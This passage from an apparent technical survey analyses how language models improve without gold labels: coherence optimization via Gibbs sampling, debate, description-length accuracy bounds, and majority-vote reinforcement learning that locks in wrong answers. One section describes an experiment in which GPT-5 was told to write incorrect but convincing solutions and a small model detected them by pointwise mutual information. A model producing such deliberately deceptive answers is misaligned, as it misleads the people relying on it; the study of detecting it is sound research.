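1. Start with any set of answers.
2. Pick a question at random and delete its answer.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their current answers, and sample a new answer to this one.
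4. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the sampler visits each set in proportion to its probability. A setting $\beta$ makes the visits proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(\pi)}$, so a larger $\beta$ concentrates them on the more probable sets. In the sauce example, mayo on both gets 30% of the visits at $\beta = 1$ and 79% at $\beta = 5$.

The long run can be very long, though. The sampler changes one answer at a time, so to get from mustard and ketchup to mayo on both, it has to pass through a combination that almost never occurs. If the zeros in the table are exact, it can't get there at all. A sampler that starts in a coherent but false set can get stuck for the same reason. Wen and colleagues saw something similar with ICM. When they started with every claim labeled, either randomly or with the model's own first guess, the search often got stuck in a poor solution. This is one reason ICM starts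 with only a handful of labels.

Debate is the method closest to this procedure. Copies of a model argue for and against a claim, and each rewrites its argument after reading the other's. If the two sides take turns, this is exactly Gibbs sampling with two questions, why the claim is correct and why it is incorrect. In the published pseudocode, however, both sides reply at the same time to the other's argument from the previous round. The two current arguments then come from separate chains of replies, so the pair no longer follows the joint probabilities. Even when the sides take turns, the process settles on two arguments that fit together without determining which side is right. When debate is used to supervise AI, a judge normally decides that, and the theory doesn't cover the judge.

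A simple bootstrap goes through the questions once, adding each answer to the prompt for the next and never revising any. At $\beta = 1$ this samples from exactly the right distribution, but that distribution is just the prior, so coherence doesn't increase. Qiu and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how quickly extra context stops mattering, that the error is at most proportional to $|\beta - 1|$ when $\beta$ is close to 1. The approximation can break down when $\beta$ is far above 1, which is where the optimization happens. For example, a bootstrap that always took the most probable answer would start with mustard or "other" on the burger and could never end with mayo on both.

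ICM's mutual predictability is similar to coherence, but it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, while coherence uses only the earlier ones. Suppose that 1% of diners put mayo on both foods, nobody puts it on only one, and the other four combinations share the remaining 99% equally. Mayo on both now has a coherence of −6.64, far below the −2.01 of mustard with ketchup. But each mayo answer follows with certainty from the other, so its mutual predictability is 0, the highest possible score, against −2 for mustard with ketchup. A closed system of beliefs can be like this, with every belief following from the rest but hardly anyone holding any of them.

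With thousands of loosely related questions, the two scores should nearly agree, because the first few hundred answers are enough to learn the pattern from and later ones change the predictions little. This is a reasonable assumption for ICM's usual datasets.

The theory does not cover majority-vote reward. But if a model's answers to different questions were independent, their joint probability would be the product of their individual probabilities, so the most coherent set would contain the most probable answer to each question. A majority vote over many samples would select the same set.

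### What the bound guarantees

To connect coherence to truth, Qiu and colleagues turn to semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has gold labels for only $N$ randomly chosen questions. If the learner can choose any set of answers, it can match every gold label and still be wrong on every other question. The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions. Here the penalty grows with description length.

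Let $\alpha(\pi)$ be the accuracy of a set of answers on all questions and $\alpha_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ its accuracy on the labeled ones. Write $L(\pi) = -\chi(\pi)$ for the set's description length in bits. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following holds for every set at once:

$$|\alpha(\pi) - \alpha_{\text{train}}(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2L(\pi) + \log_2(e/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The reason is a counting argument. Few sets of answers have a short description, so it is unlikely that any of them matches the gold labels by luck. With 1,000 gold labels and $\delta = 0.05$, if a set takes 50 bits to describe, its accuracy on all questions is within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the labeled ones. At 500 bits the margin is 71 points, and at 1,000 bits the bound gives no information.

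Now let the learner choose the set $\hat\pi$ with the highest labeled accuracy after subtracting the penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the true answers. Then

$$\alpha(\hat\pi) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = 2L(\pi^*) + \log_2 e$$

so the floor on accuracy depends on how many bits the truth takes. With the same 1,000 labels, it is 70% if the truth takes 20 bits and 54% if it takes 50. Above about 250 bits, or a quarter of a bit per label, there is no floor at all.

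The prior decides how many bits the truth takes, and the main result, Theorem 5.5, is about which prior to use. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the right answers come and $P$ the prior that defines the description lengths. Up to small terms,

$$\alpha(\hat\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}[\alpha(\pi)] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(e/\delta)}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{N\log_2(e/\delta)}}\,\big(H[D] + \mathrm{KL}[D \,\|\, P]\big)$$

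The first term is 1 if every question has one fixed right answer. The second is the penalty for having few labels. The entropy $H[D]$ is the average number of bits the right answers would take under a perfect prior, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}[D\,\|\,P]$ is the average number of extra bits they take because the prior is imperfect. (The published formula has a plus sign in front of $H[D]$, which conflicts with a step in its proof, but this does not affect the choice of prior.) Only the divergence depends on $P$, so the prior closest to $D$ gives the highest floor. Qiu and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the closest prior available.

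They have proved that, among methods that penalize description length, this prior maximizes a lower bound on accuracy. A method with a higher lower bound is not necessarily more accurate. For example, one method could have a lower bound of 54% and an accuracy of 80%, while another has a lower bound of 40% and an accuracy of 90%. The revised paper acknowledges this. Its experiments never compare coherence with other regularizers, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and it names that comparison as the most important next step.

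### Where the labels are hidden

ICM and related methods have no gold labels for their task, so $N = 0$ and the bounds above guarantee nothing, yet the methods work. The proposed explanation is that the labels are in the pretraining text, which is full of questions with answers, exercises with solutions and claims with corrections. This is consistent with the starting premise of *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) that self-improvement cannot create information the model does not already have.

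An identity from probability theory shows how the old labels act on new questions. Write "old" for the answers in the pretraining text and "new" for the answers that the method is choosing:

$$\log P(\text{new} \mid \text{old}) + \log P(\text{old}) = \log P(\text{old} \mid \text{new}) + \log P(\text{new})$$

The old answers, here the pretraining text, are fixed, so $\log P(\text{old})$ is a constant. Maximizing the coherence of the new answers under a pretrained model therefore means jointly maximizing how well they fit one another and how well they predict the pretraining text. Suppose one set of new answers has a probability of 0.6 on its own and predicts the pretraining text with probability 0.3, while another set has a probability of 0.4 and predicts the text with probability 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.36, so maximizing coherence selects the second set.

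This looks very much like the learner in the theorems, which balances accuracy on labeled questions against description length. But it isn't the same. The identity contains a log-probability where the theorem has an accuracy, and it contains the description length itself where the theorem has its square root. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two objectives agree if the number of unlabeled questions is right. Their estimate of the right number is

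$$\frac{c^2}{4r} \times \text{number of labeled questions}$$

where $r$ is the description length per unlabeled answer and $c$ is the description length per labeled answer divided by the error rate on those questions. With half a bit per answer in both cases and an error rate of 20%, one should use about three unlabeled questions for each labeled one. They support this with a heuristic argument and use it only as a rough guide. So the claim that matters most for unsupervised methods, that coherence is enough without labels for the task, is the one without a proof.

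There is a second gap, and I think it is the more serious one for this subject—

the theorem concerns right answers, while pretraining concerns text. Pretraining does minimize a divergence of the kind in the theorem, but it is the divergence from what people write. Where people mostly write the truth, the difference hardly matters. Where they don't, the prior that is closest to the text can be far from the truth.

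*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) instead defines *coherence* as a constraint, and the improved model is the one closest to the original among all models that satisfy it. This method also relies on the original model being nearly right, and the paper shows that one natural way of making the method robust cannot bring a general improvement.

### Failures the theory predicts

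The most obvious failure occurs when the truth takes too many bits to encode under the prior. The sun-poem test is an extreme case because each intended label is close to a coin flip for the model and so takes about one bit to encode, at least until enough labels have revealed the rule.

Another comes from asking too many unlabeled questions on a topic the pretraining text barely covers. Suppose the true pattern of answers about a rare disease takes 0.5 bits per question to encode, and a simpler false pattern takes 0.4. The few relevant texts take 20 more bits to encode under the false pattern. With 100 questions, the false pattern saves only 10 bits on the answers, so the true pattern has the shorter total encoding. With 1,000 questions, the false pattern saves 100 bits and still loses only 20 on the texts, so it has the shorter encoding. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the damage to accuracy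 can be arbitrarily large. This may partly explain why Shrivastava and colleagues' unsupervised methods gained so little from larger training sets, though there are other possible explanations.

Optimization can also magnify a small bias in the prior. If a model gives one set of answers a probability of 0.52 and its rival 0.48, the first gets 83% of the visits at $\beta = 20$ and nearly all of them at $\beta = 100$. Qiu and colleagues expect a small bias to do little harm to accuracy, because it changes the description length of the truth only slightly. This is right about the bound, but less reassuring for a particular topic on which the favored set happens to be false. They worry more that strong optimization could destroy traits that developers try to preserve through the prior, such as readable writing.

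Qiu and colleagues found that text sometimes became unnatural after many rounds of sampling. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The style of the emotional answers gradually spread to the whole set, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style, not correctness, and the researchers say they chose the setup in which the effect was clearest.

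They suggest stopping earlier, using fewer unlabeled questions, or sampling at a higher temperature. But someone has to measure accuracy or readability along the way to find the right setting, so the method still needs an outside check.

### The conspiracy theory objection

A conspiracy theory can be highly coherent because each of its claims supports the others and it has an explanation for every piece of contrary evidence. So a method that selects for coherence might produce one.

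Qiu and colleagues reply that most conspiracy theories contradict much of the pretraining text, which makes them improbable from the start of the search, however well their parts fit together. Models that reason at greater length should also notice contradictions that are not obvious from the text. They add that, historically, conflict with new observations has usually exposed false ideologies, such as the moral defense of slavery. They leave open whether all this is enough to single out the truth.

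The appeal to history is the weakest part of the argument, since a model that trains only on its own answers receives no new observations. The first part is much stronger and works well against a theory that few people believe, but a falsehood that the text supports is a harder test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 63% of authors repeat each of ten popular myths and that the model's prior matches the text exactly. The outcome then depends on how the myths are spread among the authors. In the first case below, 10% of authors are right about everything, and each of the rest believes any given myth with probability 0.7, independently of the other nine. In the second, 50% believe all ten myths, 24% believe none, and the remaining 26% are split evenly on each.

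| | Share who repeat each myth | Probability of all ten myths | Probability of all ten truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myths scattered among authors | 63% | 0.025 (5.3 bits) | 0.100 (3.3 bits) |
| Myths held as a package | 63% | 0.50 (1.0 bit) | 0.24 (2.1 bits) |

In the first case, a majority vote on each question would get all ten wrong, but the most coherent set of answers is entirely true, because only the people who are right agree with one another. This may partly explain ICM's good result on TruthfulQA, since the benchmark's myths come from many unrelated subjects. In the second case, the myths are just as popular, and coherence optimization chooses all of them.

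Qiu and colleagues state that the prior must encode the truth in fewer bits than an average set of answers drawn from that prior. Otherwise, they expect that the method may converge on something coherent and false. The example with the package of myths meets this condition. The truth takes 2.1 bits, while an average draw takes about 4.1, because the authors who are split on every myth produce very improbable combinations. But the myths take only 1.0 bits, so the method still selects them over the truth. Gold labels for a few of the ten questions could reverse the result, but the only labels in this example are the ones in the text.

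Experiments on pretraining show the same contrast between scattered and systematic errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* trained small transformers from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, counting every error that could have occurred. When the errors followed one false rule, models of all sizes up to 86 million parameters gave it 44–49%, or nearer 50% after a correction for the shorter length of the wrong solutions. The share stayed at about 50% in models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the false rule was also more common than the truth, the model preferred the false solution in most pairs, 72% of them with 60% false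 solutions in training and 90% with 80%.

The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, which lost some probability to the truth. Making that rule more complicated, by requiring up to 64 constants instead of one, gave the truth no further advantage. This counts against the idea that truth wins because it is simpler. It does not contradict the coherence theory, which measures description length by the model's own probabilities rather than by a rule's complexity. The models were small and the problems mostly synthetic, and the experiments concern what a model learns in pretraining, so they don't show what self-training would do next.

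### What the experiments add

The most direct test is whether more coherent answers are more accurate. Qiu and colleagues ran 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling on GSM8K problems with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over 100 runs, its accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, although it slipped a little in the late rounds. This is a real gain, but the theory predicts success on grade-school arithmetic, where the truth is probably the dominant pattern.

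In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of several sizes as priors. They tested base models, chat models trained on human preferences, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. Each prior scored the coherence of answers that eight other models had given to open-ended research questions. The researchers measured how closely these scores followed the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. Small priors of all three kinds did about equally well. As the priors grew, the base models improved the most relative to the others, followed by the reasoning models and then the chat models.

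That order fits the theorem if preference training moves a model away from the distribution of right answers. But the evidence is thin. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The LMArena ratings also measure what people like, which is a poor substitute for truth, especially on research questions that most voters could not check. If anything, chat models should do best on such a measure, so their last place is more interesting.

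The last experiment asked whether a weak model can detect deception that it does not understand. GPT-5 solved groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a benchmark of difficult applied mathematics, once honestly and once with instructions to be incorrect but convincing. The judge was a Qwen3 model with just 0.6 billion parameters. When it scored the solutions one by one, by their log-probability, the deceptive ones came out ahead. Qiu and colleagues then calculated how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the judge saw them together:

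$$\text{PMI} = \chi(\pi) - \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid s_n)$$

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, called pointwise mutual information. The proposed explanation is that a deceptive solution cannot include true statements that would expose it, so it is plausible alone but fits poorly with solutions to related problems.

However, pointwise mutual information and coherence can rank solutions differently. Suppose the honest solutions have a joint log-probability of −100 and separate log-probabilities that sum to −130, while the deceptive ones have −95 and −115. The honest solutions have higher pointwise mutual information, 30 bits against 20, but the deceptive ones are more coherent because their joint log-probability is higher, so an algorithm that maximized coherence would choose them. The experiment therefore supports pointwise mutual information as a way to detect deception more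 than it supports coherence as a training objective.

It is also unclear what the judge detected. A model this small can hardly follow the mathematics, so it may have responded to differences in style between honest and deceptive writing. The false solutions also did not have to share a single mistaken method, so they were closer to scattered myths than to a consistent package. Qiu and colleagues argue that a deceiver who had to be plausible across many related questions would in effect have to tell the truth. That holds only if no false account fits the prior as well as the true one, and the experiment did not include a deceiver who was trying to be consistent.

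## How majority-vote training locks in the first answer

Unlike ICM and bootstrapping, majority-vote reward handles each question separately, and the model votes again after every update. He et al. showed that, for a single question, the model eventually gives the answer that won the first vote every time, if their assumptions hold. This movement of probability onto answers the model already prefers is called sharpening.

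### One question through three updates

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. The trainer then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. The divergence grows as the two models' probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. (In the Gibbs sampler a larger $\beta$ meant stronger optimization, but here it means weaker.) The best possible model under this objective has a well-known form:

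$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With majority-vote reward, $r$ is 1 for a response that ends in the majority answer and 0 for any other. The update therefore multiplies the probability of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the other answers alone, and then rescales everything. If the reference is the previous version of the model, and that version gave the majority answer with probability $p$, the new probability is

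$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.60, the right answer with 0.30, and something else with 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. Multiplying the wrong answer's probability by this factor gives 1.63, while the other probabilities still add up to 0.40. Dividing by the total of 2.03 gives the wrong answer a new probability of 0.80.

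| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The right answer starts half as likely as the wrong one and ends up about a fortieth as likely. It stays three times as likely as the other answers because the update treats all losing answers alike. If the right answer had started at 0.60, the same update would have raised it to 0.97.

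Real training is slower because He and colleagues take only one gradient step per vote, which moves the model part of the way to the full update. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the wrong answer would take about 40 steps to reach 0.97.

The formula also idealizes the penalty. The default runs of He and colleagues had no penalty, so the learning rate and the number of steps determined how fast the model changed. When trainers include a penalty, the reference is often the original model and not the previous version. The updates then stop compounding, and with $\beta = 1$ the probability of the wrong answer in the example would never exceed 0.80. But trainers usually choose a much smaller $\beta$. He and colleagues tried 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$ and raises that limit to practically 1. The penalty made little difference in their runs.

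### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 under two assumptions:

1. The same answer wins every vote.
2. Every update makes that answer more likely.

In the limit, the model always gives the answer that won the first vote. The different solutions that reach that answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the reasoning can still vary.

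The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated, because a probability could go from 0.60 to 0.65 to 0.675 and so on, rising forever without passing 0.70. The proof therefore makes the stronger assumption that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. The remaining probability then shrinks geometrically. With full updates and $\beta = 1$, each update eventually leaves about 37% of it.

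To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems for 50 steps, with 1,024 samples in each vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to above 98% at the last. So an answer can take over from a small initial share if it is more common than any other. But the test covered only four problems, and its conditions suited the theorem, because chance rarely decides a vote with 1,024 samples. The ordinary runs used eight.

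### Rewards for confidence

Other rewards that a model computes from its own outputs sharpen too. One common choice is the log-probability that the model assigned to its response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes this reward as reinforcing whatever the model already finds plausible, and the formula above shows how. Substituting $r = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

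With $\beta = 1$, the update squares every probability and rescales. A milder method rewards each response by the share of samples that agree with it, so minority answers get partial credit. The table shows the result of one full update with each reward on the earlier example, assuming each answer has only one possible response.

| Reward ($\beta = 1$) | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
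|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Log-probability | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

All three favor the same answer here, but they can disagree when several solutions lead to the same answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time through six different solutions, each with probability 0.10, and the wrong answer 40% of the time through a single stock solution. The right answer wins the vote. But squaring the probabilities gives $6 \times 0.01 = 0.06$ for the right answer and 0.16 for the wrong one, so after normalizing, the log-probability reward raises the wrong answer from 40% to 73%.

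Entropy-based rewards work on individual tokens. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens, so rewarding low entropy concentrates the probability on a few. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. He and colleagues give only a proof sketch that most of these rewards sharpen the model's distribution. The sketch leaves out self-certainty, since a more probable response doesn't always have higher self-certainty. They still expect this reward to sharpen the distribution, because near-uniform probabilities score badly.

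*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues' interpretation that the benefit of sharpening is computational rather than statistical. Sharpening makes the model more likely to produce in one attempt a good answer that it would otherwise have found only by sampling many times. When the model favors a wrong answer, sharpening removes the right answers it used to produce occasionally.

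### Training on single problems

He and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. The greedy response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with, right or wrong.

The experiment rewarded average log-probability per token rather than agreement with the majority vote, so it supports sharpening in general more than the theorem itself. Even the three changes fit the general idea, because the greedy response may not earn the highest reward. Picking the likeliest token at each step can lead to an unlikely solution. In the two problems that improved, the greedy response was wrong at first, but the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the one that got worse, the sample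 with the highest reward kept switching between right and wrong.

### How the correct answer disappears

Votes are less stable in a normal training run, which covers many questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through majority-vote training with three models on four mathematics benchmarks. They tracked the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next.

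The effect was strongest for a small Llama model on MATH-500. Among problems that the model never learned or got much worse at, the correct answer won about 58% of the majority votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third. It appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after the flips stopped. Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. They think a right and a wrong answer compete at first, then each win for the wrong answer makes the right one rarer, until the wrong answer wins every time.

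Lin and colleagues selected problems for their poor final results, which explains part of this decline. The high starting point is more informative because it shows that the correct answer was often winning the vote before it disappeared.

They also found that the model rarely recovered on such problems, which the update formula helps to explain. After five full updates in the earlier example, the right answer has a probability of about 0.3%, and a batch of 32 responses has only a 10% chance of containing it. Even with gold labels, there would usually be no correct response in the batch to reward. Some methods therefore try to protect correct minority answers early. *CoRE* (2026), for instance, lets a smaller but more coherent group of responses outvote a larger one.

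Lin and colleagues also counted how many problems got worse. They called a problem degraded if the share of correct responses started at half or more and later fell by more than 20 percentage points, and learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least half.

| Model, trained on MATH-500 | Degraded problems | Learned problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
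| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The Llama figure is hard to believe. The share of correct responses on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, which should have lowered the model's overall accuracy by about 34 points. But its reported accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, and the model learned too few problems to make up the difference. Lin and colleagues say that the average hides the damage, but a loss of that size would have lowered the average. Perhaps the two measurements score responses differently. Until that is clear, the counts are weaker evidence than the fact that the flips stop before accuracy diverges.

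### Which rewards were wrong

In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared every reward in a majority-vote training run with gold labels. The run trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 MATH-500 questions for 90 updates.

| | Received the reward | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 56,183 | 1,116 |
| Wrong responses | 4,363 | 30,498 |

About 94% of the rewards were correct, though the share was slightly lower in the last 15 updates than in the first 15. In the last 15, 82% of the errors rewarded a wrong response, and the rest failed to reward a correct one. Both kinds of error occur only when a wrong answer wins the vote. Over the whole run, training rewarded about four wrong responses for every correct response it failed to reward.

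A low number of correct responses without credit can therefore mean that few correct responses were left, so it is not reassuring. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same questions, 27,737 wrong responses received credit and only 1,084 correct ones did not, a ratio of about 26 to 1.

Wilson and colleagues measured the same imbalance by subtracting accuracy from the average majority-vote reward. The difference equals the share of responses that were wrong but rewarded minus the share that were correct but unrewarded. It grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during a majority-vote run but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 during a run with gold labels. The growth therefore seems to come from rewarding agreement with the majority rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

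Shen and colleagues also drew 32 responses per question from the trained models. The gap between the first two columns below is the share of questions on which at least one response was correct but the majority answer was wrong.

| Model and questions | Vote-trained: at least one correct | Vote-trained: majority correct | Gold-trained: at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 83.2% | 93.2% |
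| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 77.5% | 65.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 92.5% | 84.8% | 94.8% |

The second row is the best evidence that majority-vote training can remove correct answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found a correct answer at least once on 90% of the AMC questions. Majority-vote training lowered this to 77.5%, while training on gold labels raised it to 92.5%. The AMC set has only 40 questions, so the drop is five questions. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the figure from 89% to 93%, perhaps because a third of the model's responses before training had no readable final answer.

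One MATH-500 question asks for the smallest integer at which $\sqrt{x-1}/(x-2)$ is defined. The root requires $x$ to be at least 1 and the denominator requires that $x$ not be 2, so the answer is 1. A common mistake gives 3, as if $x$ had to be greater than 2. After majority-vote training, the model answered 3 in all 32 samples. In a second run, a separate model trained on gold labels from other questions corrected the rewards. It picked out the minority answer 1 three times, and 24 of the 32 final samples were right. Shen and colleagues chose this example for its large contrast, but it shows that the model could reach the right answer.

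Such losses are more likely on difficult questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Gold labels are also hardest to get for difficult questions.

### When the first answer does not win

The theorem's first assumption often fails in practice. In every flip that Lin and colleagues recorded, the majority changed. Their degraded problems contradict the theorem's prediction most clearly. The correct answer began with at least half of the responses on these problems, so nearly all of them would have ended up right if training locked in the first majority.

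Chance explains some of the flips, since small samples add noise, which Wang and colleagues separate from bias. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.45 and one wrong answer with probability 0.55, the right answer still wins 38% of votes with nine samples and about 21% with 63. A full update at $\beta = 1$ after such a win would raise the right answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.69, making it the new favorite. A correct favorite can lose its lead in the same way. On close questions, the answer that training locks in depends partly on luck in the early votes. Smaller updates reduce this effect because no single vote moves the model far.

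The theorem also simplifies by treating each question alone, although all questions change the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues looked at the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 and found that the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66. That is about three times as many as chance would produce, judging by how often two halves of the same set of samples disagreed. On these problems, training on the other questions outweighed the rewards for the wrong answer.

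He and colleagues also found that training made a model more accurate than its original majority vote, as in the earlier TTRL results on MATH-500. After majority-vote training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 68.1% of single attempts. Before training, its majority vote over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time.

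## Why wrong votes can still improve a model

A wrong majority pushes a model towards a wrong answer, yet majority-vote training often performs almost as well as training on gold labels. One reason is that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. Of ten responses, three end in 15, one ends in 12, and six end in six other numbers. The vote picks 15, which rewards three wrong responses and gives 0 to the correct one. But the remaining six are wrong and also get 0, as they would with a gold label. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a TTRL run in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were.

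This can't be the whole explanation. If no response to a question is correct, a gold label gives no training signal, but majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Most of the rewards may then be correct, but the whole update favors a wrong answer.

Wilson and colleagues look for the rest of the explanation in the batch, the set of questions the trainer combines into one update.

### Each question moves with the batch

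For each question, the trainer computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would make high-reward responses more likely and the others less likely. It adds up the gradients of all the questions in the batch and applies the total. Since the model uses the same parameters for every question, the total affects its answers to each one.

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of that change comes from the question itself. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the output on that question less than twice as much as an equal step along another question's gradient. For two Qwen3 models and batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output. For a small Llama model and a batch of 64, it caused 0.83%. In batches of eight, it caused 3% to 30%.

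These percentages make a question's own influence look smaller than it is. A step ten times as long changed the output a hundred times as much, so the measure of change grows with the square of the step's length. On a linear scale, 0.38% would be about 6%, which is still far less than the influence of the other questions.

Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong, all from the first batch of the main training run, which used Qwen3-4B-Base. They estimated that the majority-vote update for the whole batch made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions. Almost all of the improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which contributed about as much under majority vote as under gold labels.

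### Which errors cancel

Whether the batch total points the right way depends on how the errors add up. Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the total gradient with gold labels and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the total with majority-vote reward on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1 - \beta)\, G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

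Here $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that majority vote fails to deliver. Moderate shrinkage does little harm, because it works like a lower learning rate. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which moves the model somewhere that gold labels would not. Its size relative to the gold update, $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, is given by

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\,\rho_g}$$

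- $B$ is the number of questions in the batch.
- $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of questions whose majority answer is wrong.
- $s_e$ is the typical length of the error that a wrong majority adds to a question's gradient, counting only the part at right angles to the gold update.
- $s_g$ is the typical length of a question's gold gradient.
- $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors of different questions, from 0 for no shared direction to 1 for the same direction.
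- $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the gold gradients of different questions.

The formula follows from how steps add up. Someone who takes 100 one-meter steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 meters from the start, while 100 steps in one direction cover 100 meters. Similarly, the sum of errors with no shared direction grows with the square root of their number. Gold gradients do share a direction, if only slightly, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to their number and outgrows the sum of the errors, however many labels are wrong. But if the errors share a direction too, $R_\perp$ approaches $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and increasing the batch size cannot lower it further.

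The table shows $R_\perp$ for an invented case in which 40% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients ($\rho_e = 0.02$) | Errors four times as aligned ($\rho_e = 0.08$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
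| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With 16 questions the three cases look much alike. With 256, the number in Wilson and colleagues' training runs, they are far apart.

Errors that point directly against the gold update count as shrinkage, so the formula leaves them out. If they are large enough to make $\beta$ greater than 1, the update points backwards. A shared error can therefore do more damage than the misdirection figure suggests.

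### Measuring the direction of the update

To see which case applies to real votes, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. They could then calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same responses.

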